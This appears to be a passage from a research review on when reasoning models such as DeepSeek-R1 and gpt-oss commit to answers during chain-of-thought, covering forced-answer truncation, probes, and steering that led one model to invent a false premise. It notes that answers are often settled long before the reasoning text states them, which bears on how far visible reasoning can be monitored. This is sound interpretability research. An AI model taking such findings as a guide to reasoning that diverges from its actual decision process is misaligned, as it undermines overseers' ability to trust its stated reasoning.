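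In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between tasks in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut the reasoning off at different points and forced an answer. They also trained a probe that combines the states of all tokens so far, and had another model judge whether the text had reached a conclusion. On MMLU, forced answers and the probe often matched the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

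A strong early preference may not match the final answer. On a question about Python, the probe initially gave 90% confidence to the answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 corrected its reading of the question, which specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched answers.

Preferences also change often in agents, which are models that choose actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) forced the model to choose at many points in its reasoning and found an average of 6.0 switches before the preference settled. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a choice, the preference settled a median of 523 tokens before that statement.

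Other studies place the settling point differently, partly because they define it differently. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) defines it as the sentence that most raises confidence in the final answer. That sentence came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the first point after which every forced answer is correct. That point usually came near the end, even though models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone.

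A rule this strict makes even a model that is usually right appear to settle late. Suppose a model's forced answer has an independent 90% chance of being correct at each of 20 checks. The final unbroken run of correct answers would average about 8 checks, so the model would seem to settle more than halfway through, although its accuracy never changed.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether answers were fixed. When they replaced the reasoning in correct responses with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually did not need their own reasoning to reach those answers. The researchers then supplied reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the final answer had been almost perfectly predictable, this changed more than half of the answers in every model.

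Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction during the response also changed answers, more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, the model generated the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used it to support the new answer. But the push continued while the model wrote the final answer, so it may have raised the answer token's score directly. Stopping the push just before the final answer would show whether the altered reasoning is enough to change the answer.
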